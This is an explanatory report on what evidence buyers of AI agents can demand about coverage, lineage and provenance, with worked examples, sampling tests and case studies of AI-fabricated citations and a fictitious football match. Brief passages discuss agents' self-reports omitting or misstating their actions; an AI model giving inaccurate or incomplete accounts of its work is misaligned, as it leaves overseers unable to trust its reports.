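# Evidence of data coverage and lineage when buying AI agents

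## Buying an agent whose answers feed decisions

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps, choosing for itself what to search for, read and calculate. Ministries, police forces and companies buy agents to read more material than their staff can, such as consultation responses or case files, and to report what it contains. An official then makes a decision based on the report, usually without having read the material, because the agent was bought to save people that reading.

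A careful buyer will want to know how much of the relevant material the agent read for such a report (coverage), where each statement came from (lineage), and whether a second run would give the same result (reproducibility). Provenance is a related term for the history of the source documents themselves: who made them, when, how and under what rights. Few contract clauses address any of this. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), 77% of the provisions in AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah are standard boilerplate, and 5.3% address transparency of any kind.

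### What happens between instruction and answer

Suppose a transport ministry plans to close a bridge and asks the public for comment. It receives 12,000 submissions, 11,200 through an online form and 800 as letters, and buys an agent to report what respondents say about the closure. The ministry and its figures, here and in later sections, are invented.

An official types an instruction. The agent's language model generates a plan and then a tool call, which is a request to another program such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. Ordinary software around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the model's working text. The model generates its next step from this longer text, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. A run is one such execution, from instruction to final answer. A trace is the record of the run's prompts, tool calls, results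 and outputs, and it exists only if someone has kept it.

Submissions can drop out at every step:

- **Plan.** The agent may look only in the database of online responses, because the letters sit in a separate folder.
- **Search.** Software has to turn scanned letters into text before any search can find them, and a page of faint handwriting may come out blank. A search for "bridge closure" may return only the fifty best matches, and a respondent who wrote about "losing the crossing" may not be among them.
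- **Retrieve.** Many systems fetch passages instead of whole documents. The agent may receive the paragraph in which a respondent objects and miss the next one, where she names the terms on which she would agree.
- **Read.** A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a run grows long, the software may cut or condense what came earlier.
- **Compute.** A count of supporters and opponents may come from code that runs over a complete table, or from the model's impression of the passages in front of it. On the page the two kinds of number look alike.
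- **Write.** The model compresses what remains into a few paragraphs, and minority views are easy to lose here.

Better designs avoid some of these losses. For instance, an agent can work through a register of all 12,000 submissions and open them one at a time. But the official who receives the report cannot tell which design produced it, because a sentence that begins "Most respondents" reads the same whether it is based on 12,000 submissions or 400. Asking the agent does not settle the matter, because a reply that it reviewed every submission is more text from the same model and may be false. A reliable count has to come from the software that opened the files.

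### Stages of a purchase, and who holds the records

Most larger purchases pass through six stages. In the specification, the buyer writes down the task and the conditions a product must meet. In the tender, vendors submit bids and the buyer compares them. In the pilot, the buyer tries one or more of the products on a sample of real material. At acceptance, the buyer checks the delivered system against the contract and releases payment. During operation, which often lasts years, the vendor may change the software or its underlying model. At renewal, the buyer decides whether to continue.

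Buyers have the most bargaining power before signing the contract, and regain only part of it at acceptance and renewal. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), which advises governments on procurement, therefore recommends tying payments to "tested functionality and go-live results" and securing full access to data in case the buyer wants to leave. According to the Partnership's *Your role as a procurement officer*, monitoring the system once it is running often falls to the IT department or the department that made the purchase, and only sometimes to procurement staff. The people who negotiated for a record may therefore not be the people who need it later.

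Many purchases are much simpler than this. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Buying AI* found that the public sector is mostly buying off-the-shelf licences for productivity software. These buyers have little room to write their own specifications, and any records they get are likely to be the ones the product already keeps.

Those records lie in several hands. The ministry in the example would probably buy from an integrator, a firm that builds a product on a model that another company develops. It would have a contract with the integrator and perhaps none with the developer. A typical division looks like this:

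| Party | Records it usually holds |
|---|---|
| Buyer | The submissions and the register that lists them; the official's instruction; the final report |
| Integrator | Logs of text extraction; the search index; the prompts that its software adds to the official's instruction; tool calls and their results; the version of the model in use |
| Model developer | Records of the training data; changes between model versions; server logs of requests, for as long as its terms provide |

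The buyer thus holds the material and the answer, while the integrator holds the record of most of what happened in between. The buyer can keep that trace itself if the software runs in its own cloud account.

Having a record also does not show that the record is right. "Our agent reads every submission" is a vendor's claim. A log that lists 12,000 identifiers, each with a status, is a document that supports the claim, but the vendor's own software wrote it. The buyer can test the claim by drawing forty letters at random, finding each one in the log, and comparing the text the agent received with the paper original. This test takes staff time and covers only the letters sampled, but its result does not depend on the vendor's word. That matters because, as the Open Contracting Partnership warns, some vendors exaggerate.

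Two public failures in 2025 show what happens when the records in the middle are missing. In both, people put requests to AI tools and passed on the results, rather than having an agent carry out a long task by itself. But the answers led to decisions in the same way an agent's would, and official letters document that path in unusual detail.

### Deloitte's report for an Australian department

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, told the Associated Press (2025) that he had found up to 20 errors in it and alerted the media.

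On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of problems with the report's references. According to letters and emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released, the report attributed two books to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that did not appear to exist. It gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and cited it to support a point about modular software design that had little to do with the article's argument. A second set of papers from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) includes a further query about a quotation from a federal judge, which the report placed at paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

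Deloitte (2025) explained the cause in a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September. The employment department had agreed to one use of AI, a set of ChatGPT-based tools for analysing computer code, which ran in the department's own cloud account. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, staff entered the source list, the draft citations and a prompt. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

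So the department hosted the tools it had approved, while MyAssist, with its prompts and responses, ran in a private cloud that Deloitte managed. The department also disputed Deloitte's statement that it had told the department what caused the errors. The department's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to AI.

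The department had checked the footnotes before publication. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte twelve "formatting issues", nine of them about broken web links. Crawford's supposed books had no web address, so checking links did not catch them. A lineage record, a table that matches each footnote to a stored copy of the work cited, would have exposed them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations papers include a similar table from after the scandal, with a finding for every reference and a link where possible. Several rows are marked "Unable to find". If Deloitte had been required to provide such a table with the report, the department could have seen the gaps at acceptance. The table would not have exposed every error, because Carney's article exists and only a person who opened it could see that it did not support the sentence that cited it.

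The same episode shows how a citation can make a claim seem credible when nobody checks the source. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' statement of assurance, *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, lists a review of academic literature among Deloitte's methods, with a footnote citing one of the nonexistent books attributed to Crawford. Rudge complained to the Associated Press that Deloitte had cited his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it. A list of the works the team had opened would have shown whether he was right.

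The final instalment depended on a report of professional quality, which let the department demand A$97,587.11 back. CFO Dive, a trade publication, confirmed that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000, a little more than a fifth of the contract's value. Deloitte maintained that the corrections left its findings and recommendations unchanged. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), the chief executive conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that the department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026. By December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

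### West Midlands Police and a match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. The city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on public events, had decided on 16 October that no visiting supporters should attend. It relied mainly on West Midlands Police. The force supplied a written report for a further meeting on 24 October, where the group was to reconsider the decision. One sentence in the report listed Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent match in Britain as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place.

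The force twice gave Parliament a wrong explanation. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the chief constable, Craig Guildford, attributed the sentence to "social media scraping" on 1 December and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told the committee that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected himself in a letter of 12 January, which said the source was Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, since his staff had not told him, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

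A second letter, from Guildford (2026) on 15 January, shows how the error passed from document to document. The force's intelligence manager ran the Copilot search on 5 September and emailed the results that day to the silver commander, the officer responsible for the tactical plan. The commander noted them in the plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager presented them at the first meeting of the gold group, which sets strategy. The results appeared in the written report on 23 October, 48 days after the search, and Guildford learned where they had come from eleven weeks after that.

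The evidence does not show that an imaginary match got the supporters banned. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), found that the force's spoken briefings before the decision of 16 October did not contain the errors of the later written report, although he assumed that the commanders had those errors in mind. He attributed the recommendation to confirmation bias and listed seven other inaccuracies in the report. There were other AI errors, though. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about disorder in Amsterdam in 2024 also originated in a Copilot query, and the police included some of this material in a letter to the advisory group six days before the ban.

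No record of the query, Copilot's reply, or any web pages behind that reply stayed attached to the sentence. Neither Guildford's letter nor Cooke's identifies any page behind the answer. If the email of 5 September had included such a record, the silver commander would have known that he had an AI answer without a source, and a look at West Ham's fixtures would have shown it was false. Running the query a second time would have been a weaker check, because a model can produce the same false answer twice. The record would also have kept the chief constable from giving Parliament two wrong answers. Cooke also criticised record-keeping more widely, because officers had often written their notes long after the event and one had disposed of his handwritten record of a key meeting with the Dutch police.

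A clause in the purchase contract might not have helped, since the Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Buying AI and AI in procurement* describes personal use and pilot projects as "side doors" through which AI enters government. Purchasing rules cover such use only if the organisation also has rules for its own staff. In August 2026 the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, three other officers and a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches. It has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

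In both cases the error was a false statement that people who knew the subject could recognise. Rudge had never heard of Crawford's book and thought the title preposterous. Readers can't spot an omission this way. If the transport ministry's agent never opens 300 of the 800 letters, no sentence in its report will look wrong, even to someone who knows the bridge well.

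## Coverage: how much of the relevant material was read

The transport ministry needs a list of everything its agent was supposed to consider in order to notice that 300 letters are missing. Statisticians call this list a frame. In the bridge consultation, the frame is the ministry's register of 12,000 submissions, which records an identifier, a date and a channel (online form or letter) for each one. Input coverage is the share of the frame that reached a stated stage of the agent's work. The stage must be stated because coverage measured early in the process looks better than coverage measured late.

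### Several ratios over one frame

Suppose the agent has finished its run and the integrator hands over a log with one row per submission. The log shows that the software failed to parse 600 submissions (turn them into usable text). A filter, a cheaper program that predicts which texts are relevant before the main model reads them, excluded 3,000 of the remaining 11,400. The agent opened the other 8,400, but the software cut off 1,200 of them at a length limit, so the agent read 7,200 in full. Its report cites 240 submissions.

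| Stage | Submissions | Share of the frame | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 12,000 | 100% | – |
| Parsed | 11,400 | 95% | 600 |
| Passed by the filter | 8,400 | 70% | 3,000 |
| Opened | 8,400 | 70% | 0 |
| Read in full | 7,200 | 60% | 1,200 |
| Cited | 240 | 2% | 6,960 |

"95% processed" and "60% read in full" are both true of this run. A vendor can also raise the percentage by changing the denominator: the 7,200 submissions read in full are 86% of those the agent opened. A vendor who counts only indexed items can report nearly complete coverage even if the index contains none of the letters. The ministry avoids this by deciding before the run which submissions make up the total and asking for every percentage to be calculated from that total.

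It can then check the sums. The 600 unparsed, 3,000 filtered out, 1,200 truncated and 7,200 read in full add up to 12,000, so each submission has exactly one fate. If they added up to 11,950, the software would have lost fifty submissions without recording it. (Auditors run similar completeness tests on financial records.)

A low share of cited submissions is not a fault in itself, because a readable report cannot cite 12,000 people. Whether a cited source supports its sentence is a matter of lineage. "Read in full" means that the software delivered the whole text to the model. A log can show this, but not whether the model used every paragraph. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), on a tool built by the real British department, cites research showing that models can perform worse on long inputs. The tool therefore splits responses into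 batches and goes through them several times in shuffled order.

A coverage figure can change depending on which material is counted as relevant. In 2025 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions consulted the public on disability benefits, and its *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025) reports 47,983 responses. Only 14,763 of them answered the department's own questions, by online form, email or post. Another 32,788 came from a campaigning platform that had asked its members different questions, 367 were campaign postcards, and 65 came through a petition. A tool that read only the direct responses, and read all of them, would have covered 100% of the direct responses but 31% of the total. The department analysed the campaign material separately, with its own lists of themes.

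Denominators can also change within a single page. The department counts 12,526 responses to its question about people who would lose Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and reports that over half of them (51.6%) asked it to keep the existing criteria. But the count behind that percentage is 5,917, which is 47.2% of 12,526. The percentages in the table fit a total of about 11,470, and "over half" is correct only if that smaller total is the right one.

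### Coverage by subgroup

The ministry's software could not parse 600 submissions, 480 of which are letters. It parsed 320 of 800 letters (40%) and 11,080 of 11,200 online forms (98.9%). The overall figure is still 95% because letters make up only 7% of the frame. If the people who write by hand tend to be older, or live in the village that depends on the bridge, the report will underrepresent their views, and the official who reads it won't be able to tell from the overall percentage.

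The filter and the length limit can do the same. The 1,200 truncated submissions are the longest, and may well come from engineers, bus companies and residents' groups with detailed evidence. A buyer should therefore ask for the ratios by channel, file type, language and length as well as in total. None of these requires personal data about respondents, but the register has to record them from the start. The Department for Work and Pensions' breakdown gives a single figure for online forms, emails and post, so nobody could use it to calculate the coverage of letters. It also lacks a location for 39,806 respondents, mostly because they came through other organisations' surveys.

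### Recall, accuracy and representativeness

A high coverage figure is easily mistaken for high recall or high accuracy. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the agent found, such as the share of safety objections it identified as such. An agent can read every submission and still have poor recall because it misclassifies many of them. It can also open only a tenth of the submissions and have excellent recall, if its search is good and the objectors all use the word "safety". Accuracy is whether the agent's reported findings are correct. An agent may find every safety objection but also wrongly count two hundred complaints about noise as safety objections.

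The submissions the agent read are representative if they resemble the ones it didn't read. A small random sample can be more representative than a larger one that isn't random. If the ministry drew 400 submissions at random and had people read them, it could estimate the share that opposes the closure to within about five percentage points. The 7,200 that the agent read in full might give a worse estimate, because letters and long submissions are underrepresented among them.

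If only three respondents point out that the diversion route floods every winter, a random sample of 400 has about a 90% chance of missing all three. A ministry can use a good sample to estimate how common an opinion is, but it needs coverage and recall to find out whether anybody raised a particular problem. Even complete coverage represents only those who responded. The Department for Transport reminds its analysts that respondents select themselves, and in its guidance it prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages.

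### The elusion test

The ministry's filter set aside 3,000 submissions that the agent never opened. Lawyers have long had the same problem. In American lawsuits each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of millions, and many firms use software that predicts which ones are relevant. A federal court first approved this practice, known as technology-assisted review, in a 2012 opinion, according to Practical Law's *E-Discovery Bulletin* (2016). To check the software, people run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents it rejected and count the relevant ones. The software vendor Relativity's documentation, *Review validation statistics*, defines elusion as the share of documents in the rejected pile that are relevant, and calls it the pile's "error rate".

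Say the agent reports 900 safety objections. The ministry draws 600 of the 3,000 rejected submissions at random, and its staff find 6 safety objections among them. The calculation then runs as follows:

- Elusion is 6 / 600, or 1%.
- Applied to the whole pile, 1% of 3,000 is about 30 missed objections. With a sample of this size, the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 65.
- Recall is 900 / (900 + 30), or about 97%. At the ends of the interval it is 99% and 93%.

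At a minute per submission, the test takes one person ten hours. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example with similar proportions. Reviewers find 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 from the rejected pile. The paper estimates from this that between 60 and 810 relevant documents remain in the pile, and that recall is between 83% and 99%.

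Recall can be low even when the elusion rate is low. Suppose the ministry runs the same test for objections about wheelchair access, finds the same 6 in 600, and again estimates that 30 were missed. If the agent had found only 10 such objections, its recall would be 25%. A vendor who quotes "1% elusion" without the number found has left out the figure that matters most for rare subjects.

The 97% figure also assumes that the agent correctly classified everything it opened. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that the system reviewed. The ministry's agent opened 8,400 submissions and marked 900 as safety objections, leaving 7,500 unmarked. If a sample of 300 from these also contained 6 objections, that would suggest the agent missed about 150 more, and recall would fall to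 900 / 1,080, or 83%. Staff would have to read the sampled submissions in their original form, because the text the agent received would not include an objection on page nine of a truncated letter.

They should also judge each submission without knowing whether the agent opened or rejected it. Someone who knows that a submission was rejected may expect to find nothing relevant in it. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) treats recall estimates as valid only when they rest on independent judgements of relevance, a condition that litigants seldom meet. The ministry can come close to meeting it by removing the agent's labels and mixing rejected and opened submissions in one pile.

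Sampling the filter's pile gives no information about the 600 submissions that never became text. If 300 of those contain safety objections, recall is 900 / (900 + 30 + 300), or about 73%, even if every opened submission was classified correctly. Adding the 150 misses from the previous calculation lowers it to 65%. That many objections is plausible, since most of the unparsed submissions are letters and their writers may live beside the bridge. Here, people can simply read the 600 submissions, or at least a random hundred of them.

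### Planted documents

A buyer can also test the whole path, from the scanner to the final count, by planting documents with known content. The ministry's staff write 60 submissions, each with a safety objection in varied wording, and add them to a test copy of the real material. They print some, fill in others by hand and scan them. They don't reveal to the vendor or the agent which submissions are planted. After the run, the staff count how many of the 60 appear among the agent's safety objections.

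If the agent recovers all 60 planted documents, it may have been lucky, and its true miss rate could still be above zero. An agent that misses 5% of such documents would have a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of recovering all 60. So after a perfect score, the ministry can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 5%. When the agent recovers every document, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number planted, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 documents. A single miss among 60 raises the bound from 5% to about 8%.

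The bound holds only for documents like the planted ones. If 10 of the 60 were handwritten letters, recovering all 10 would show only that the miss rate for such letters is below about 26%, so the ministry should plant more of whatever it worries about. Staff also tend to write clearer objections than the public does. An elusion sample consists of real submissions, including kinds of objection that nobody at the ministry would have thought to invent, but unlike the planted documents, it tests only the steps after parsing.

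The Department for Transport uses the same arithmetic to check whether the tool's list of themes has gaps. Its officials read a random sample of responses and use a calculator to work out how many to read. For a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each appearing in at least 5% of responses, they need to read 120 to have about a 95% chance of seeing every theme at least once. That number depends heavily on the 5% assumption. A theme that appears in 1% of responses, which is still 50 people, has a 30% chance of being absent from the same sample.

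### When there is no frame: the open web

If the ministry also asks its agent to find out how bridge closures affect ambulance times, the agent will search the web, and there is no list of all the pages it should read. A vendor can report that the agent "reviewed 140 sources" but can't honestly say what percentage of the relevant material that is.

A vendor can supply a record of the search. It should list each query with its search engine and date, the pages returned, and which of those pages the agent opened. It should also list the sources the agent tried but could not read, because of a paywall, a blocked connection or a file it could not parse, and give the reason the agent stopped, such as a spending limit. The failures are especially important because "No evidence of longer response times" is a much weaker finding if the ambulance service's statistics site refused the connection than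 if the agent searched those statistics.

The buyer can often build a partial frame. The ministry could name twelve sources that any competent researcher would check, including the ambulance service, the road accident database and the reports on earlier closures nearby, and ask for exact coverage of those twelve. Another method is to run two separate searches and compare them. If one finds 40 relevant studies, the other finds 30, and 20 appear in both, the second search found half of the first search's studies. If it also found half of all relevant studies, about 60 exist, and the two searches together found 50 of them. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. Two agents that use the same search engine will tend to find the same prominent pages, which makes the estimated total too low.

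*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that an agent can cite its sources correctly and still rely on an unrepresentative sample of evidence, because what it reads early on affects its later queries, its choice of documents and when it stops. Reports seldom warn readers about this risk. In tests with *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, research agents scored particularly low on stating what their reports cover and leave out.

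An agent's description of its work is a poor substitute for a log of its actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing messages with their action logs. In 5,115 sessions with real developers, the messages referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that saw only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. These figures don't measure dishonesty, because a good summary leaves out routine steps, and they may differ for agents that read consultation responses. The messages referred to about the same share of actions whether or not a person later had to correct the work, which suggests that a fuller message doesn't indicate a better session.

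### How much research agents leave out

To measure what reports on open questions leave out, researchers first have to build a list of what the reports should cover. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) built its lists from Wikipedia. It followed links from a starting article for up to three steps and arranged the results as a tree of related facts. A language model used parts of these trees to write 144 research questions in natural wording and a hidden checklist for each question. The checklists contained 44,102 items in total. Sixteen research agents received only the questions. A second model then checked each report against the checklist, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human reviewers.

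The best agent, Claude Opus 5, scored 57% for overall coverage, and the lowest scored 32%. These scores combine breadth (how many main directions a report takes up) with depth (how far it follows each one), so they are not simple percentages of items. They deserve a generous reading because the agents did not know the checklist and several of the questions ask for the bigger picture instead of a list, so a sensible human author would also leave out many of the items. The result still matters to a buyer who assumes that a long, well-cited report covers its subject.

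Huang and colleagues could trace the losses from stage to stage for seven of the models, which all searched the same frozen copy of Wikipedia. Each model made about ten or eleven searches per question. Qwen3.8 Max, the best of the seven, retrieved 74 pages on average, made 30 requests to open a page and included 18 or 19 valid citations in its report. Gemma 4 31B retrieved 55 pages, made 9 such requests and included 8 citations. For 24 of the questions, the researchers applied the checklist to both the retrieved material and the finished reports. The reports did not fully cover 47% of the items that the retrieved material fully covered. The loss ranged from about a third for Qwen3.8 Max to nearly two thirds for Qwen3.7 Plus, and facts further from the main subject were lost more often.

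So these agents left roughly half of what they had found out of their reports. Neither a list of cited sources nor a list of opened pages would reveal this. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate computer intrusions, sorts the gaps into three kinds: evidence that was unavailable, evidence that was available but that the agent did not acquire, and evidence that the agent acquired but did not cite. One agent scored zero in 22 cases, but in 13 of them it had acquired supporting evidence for at least one of the intruder's actions. Another scored zero in 24 cases and had acquired such evidence in only one. The first agent needs better reporting and the second needs better searching, even though their scores in these cases are the same.

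Coverage also depends on how many searches the agent runs. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, the researchers' own framework made about 10 searches per question and reached 45% coverage. An open-source research program using the same model made about 134 searches and reached 57%. Its reports were five times as long, which probably explains part of the gain, since a longer report has room for more facts. A buyer can therefore learn little from a vendor's benchmark score unless the product runs as many searches after the sale as it did in the benchmark.

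### Tools that analyse public consultations

The British government has published more evidence about reading large volumes of text than most vendors have. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult, in which a language model drafts a list of themes for each consultation question, officials edit the list, and the model then assigns the themes to every response. The Department for Transport's CAT works in largely the same way. Both tools process every response that reaches them as text, because neither uses a search to choose which ones to read. They miss a view when the list has no theme for it or when they fail to assign a theme that applies.

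The evaluations report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with precision (the share of the tool's assignments that are correct). If a reviewer assigns themes A, B and C to a response and the tool assigns A and B, recall is two thirds, precision is 1, and F1 is 0.8.

| Evaluation | What people checked | F1 | Signs of omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish cosmetic procedures | Over 2,000 responses | 0.76 | Reviewers added "Other" to 14% |
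| Consult, disability benefits | 70,738 answers | 0.82 | Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% |
| CAT, blind comparison | 9,098 answers | 0.75 | Tool missed 25% of human analysts' themes |
| CAT, live use | 720 answers | 0.93 | Tool's first list lacked 10% of the final themes |

The Scottish test shows that views can go missing when they fall outside the list of themes. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, found that reviewers used the label "Other", for a relevant point outside the list, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where a reviewer added "Other", the reviewer also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded no clear reason where a person saw one. Some of the additions were reviewers' mistakes. Reviewers later found that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that the process had condensed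 too far. The errors had little effect on the main message. Themes mostly moved about one place or less in the rankings, although in four of the six questions one theme moved by four or five places.

The larger test used the disability benefits consultation, where 125 people checked 87,738 answers in two phases. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that reviewers added 19,047 theme labels in the main phase and removed 6,498, so Consult missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. It also concludes that agreement was higher between Consult and reviewers (0.82) than among reviewers (0.71). Part of that gap probably comes from the design, because every reviewer started from Consult's labels and changed some of them. If two reviewers each change a different tenth of the answers, each still agrees with Consult on 90%, but they agree with each other on only 80%.

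CAT's results suggest how much such a starting point matters. In the blind comparison, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes (75%) that human analysts had drawn up without seeing its list, with a range of 57% to 85% on individual questions. In live use, where officials edited CAT's own list, the figure was 90%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the live consultations covered other questions and some used newer models. Still, a buyer who has to choose between them should ask for the blind figure, because people who start from a machine's list are less likely to notice what it lacks.

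Both teams also looked at subgroups. For the disability benefits consultation, the Incubator for AI found that reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.41% of answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and 4.39% from people who did not. Results for campaign responses were weaker at first. Consult's F1 against the two sets of reviewers was 0.46 and 0.42, and agreement between the reviewers was also low (0.48), though a later round with single reviewers gave 0.86. The Department for Transport found no systematic differences by age, disability, education or language on the three questions it tested. But it had recruited the respondents through an online panel, which makes it hard to study people who answer by letter, and only 11 respondents were aged 70 or over, too few to analyse.

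These evaluations start once a response is in text form. DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in May 2025, describes the model's input as "a list of free-text answers". If a department's scanner loses 480 letters, Consult can still score 0.82 on the remaining responses. That score will not reflect the loss, so the department needs its own count of how many responses it received and how many it loaded.

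Human readers miss things too. In an early test in the same record, two policy advisers made procedural errors on 29 of 1,200 responses, and some of those errors involved skipping all or part of a response. The Department for Transport says government teams sometimes analyse only a sample of responses to very large consultations. A fair comparison therefore measures the agent's coverage against what a tired team would have covered by the same deadline.

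Whether a machine's reading counts as the government having considered a response is a separate question. DSIT mentions legal concerns about preserving the need for all responses to be "appropriately read and considered". In a call for evidence on digital inclusion that drew 800 responses, officials found themes faster with Consult's theme-finding software, but according to Incubator for AI's *Insights* they still had to read every response to write the report. That would hardly be feasible with the 50,000 responses that the Independent Water Commission received. Many more departments will soon face this question. *Consult* (2026), a government page, describes a waiting list for the tool and a plan for a full rollout across government in 2027.

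## Provenance: where the data came from

Suppose 2,000 of the 11,200 online responses to the bridge consultation contain the same three paragraphs, which a haulage company put on its website for customers to copy. The coverage log correctly lists 2,000 submissions but does not record that one company wrote the text. An official who reads that 2,000 respondents fear for local businesses would want to know this.

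A text's provenance includes who wrote it and what earlier material they used. W3C, the organisation that sets technical standards for the web, defines the term in *Provenance Working Group* as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing". A provenance record can be complete and correct even if the data is wrong. For example, a record may correctly name a haulage company as the source of a claim that its lorries need a bridge, but that doesn't establish whether they do.

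### Which data a buyer should ask about

The question "What data does your agent use?" can refer to three kinds of data. The model developer trained the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The integrator may add reference material to the product, such as a table of journey times or a database of road accidents. During the run, the agent retrieves the submissions and perhaps some web pages. A vendor could describe the training data thoroughly without giving the ministry any information about the journey times.

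The retrieved material matters most for the decision on the bridge. An official who doubts one of the report's claims about the submissions needs to know who wrote the submissions it is based on. If the agent also uses web pages, its log should record at least each page's publisher, author and publication date, and the day the agent opened it.

Reference material is easy to overlook because the ministry did not choose it. If the journey times date from 2019 and a bypass opened in 2023, the agent will report the wrong detour even though it cites its source correctly. The integrator could list the publisher and date of each reference dataset in an afternoon, and the ministry's traffic engineers would probably notice that the journey times are out of date.

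Training data is harder to use as evidence because developers can't normally tell which training documents led a model to produce a particular sentence. But training data matters when an agent answers from what its model learned in training instead of from documents. This may be how Copilot produced its sentence about Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham.

To test for this, ministry staff can change the bridge's weight limit from 18 tonnes to 11 throughout a test copy of the material, switch off web access and ask the agent for the limit. If the agent answers 18, the figure came from the model or from undisclosed reference material. Staff can also delete every mention of the limit and ask again. A reliable agent would report that it could not find one.

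The programs that sort the material also learned from data. The filter that set aside 3,000 submissions may have learned what a relevant response looks like from an earlier consultation in which everyone used a web form. It might then reject letters because they open with an address and a greeting. The integrator probably has the records for this smaller training set, so the ministry can reasonably ask for them.

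Training data can distort test results too. If an integrator reports a high score on an old public consultation, the model may have been trained on the government's published analysis of that consultation. The ministry avoids this by testing on its own unpublished submissions. Finally, a developer that had no right to use its training text may be sued, which could interrupt the service.

Training data shapes everything an agent does, including how it reads a letter from an angry farmer. The ministry can measure that effect by checking the agent's recall on a sample of real letters, but could only guess at it from a list of training sources.

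### The Data & Trust Alliance's eight fields

The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, has made the best-known attempt to standardise provenance records for business data. Experts from 19 companies, including IBM, Pfizer, Mastercard and Walmart, drafted eight standards, each covering one kind of information about a dataset. The consortium published them in November 2023 in *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards*. The definitions below follow Nicastro (2023), in *AI Transparency*, and the right-hand column shows what the ministry might write about its submissions.

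| Field | What it records | The ministry's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The person, organisation, system or device behind the data | Members of the public and organisations that answered the bridge consultation |
| Lineage | The earlier datasets that make up this one | Export from the online form (11,200); scans of letters (800) |
| Legal rights | Applicable law, copyright, attribution, limits on where processing may happen | Respondents keep copyright; data protection law applies; processing in this country only |
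| Privacy and protection | Sensitive data present, and privacy techniques applied | A redaction program (version 3.2) deleted names and addresses; some health details remain |
| Generation date | When someone created the dataset | Responses: 2 March to 29 May 2026; combined file: 8 June 2026 |
| Data type | The kind of data and how it is organised | Free text, one row per submission; page images for letters |
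| Generation method | How someone produced the data | Respondents chose to take part; a contractor scanned the letters |
| Intended use and restrictions | The purpose, and who should not have access | Analysis for the closure decision; no model training; not an opinion poll |

Each dataset also receives a unique identifier, so that later records can refer to it. The lineage field lists only a dataset's parents, so "lineage" has a narrower meaning here than the full chain from an agent's answer back to its inputs.

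From the line "Respondents chose to take part", an official can tell that 70% opposition among the submissions may not mean 70% opposition in the town. The ministry can copy "No model training" into the contract. The two dates in the record would also help if letters that arrived in June turned out to be missing from the combined file.

But the record would not reveal the haulage company's 2,000 copies, because the standards describe whole datasets, as Garrepy points out in *Data & Trust Alliance Releases v1.0.0 of Data Provenance Standards*. To catch the copies, the ministry needs to record the provenance of each submission by adding columns to its register for the channel, the arrival date and any campaign whose wording the text matches. The Department for Work and Pensions must have kept similar records, since it could separate campaign responses from direct ones.

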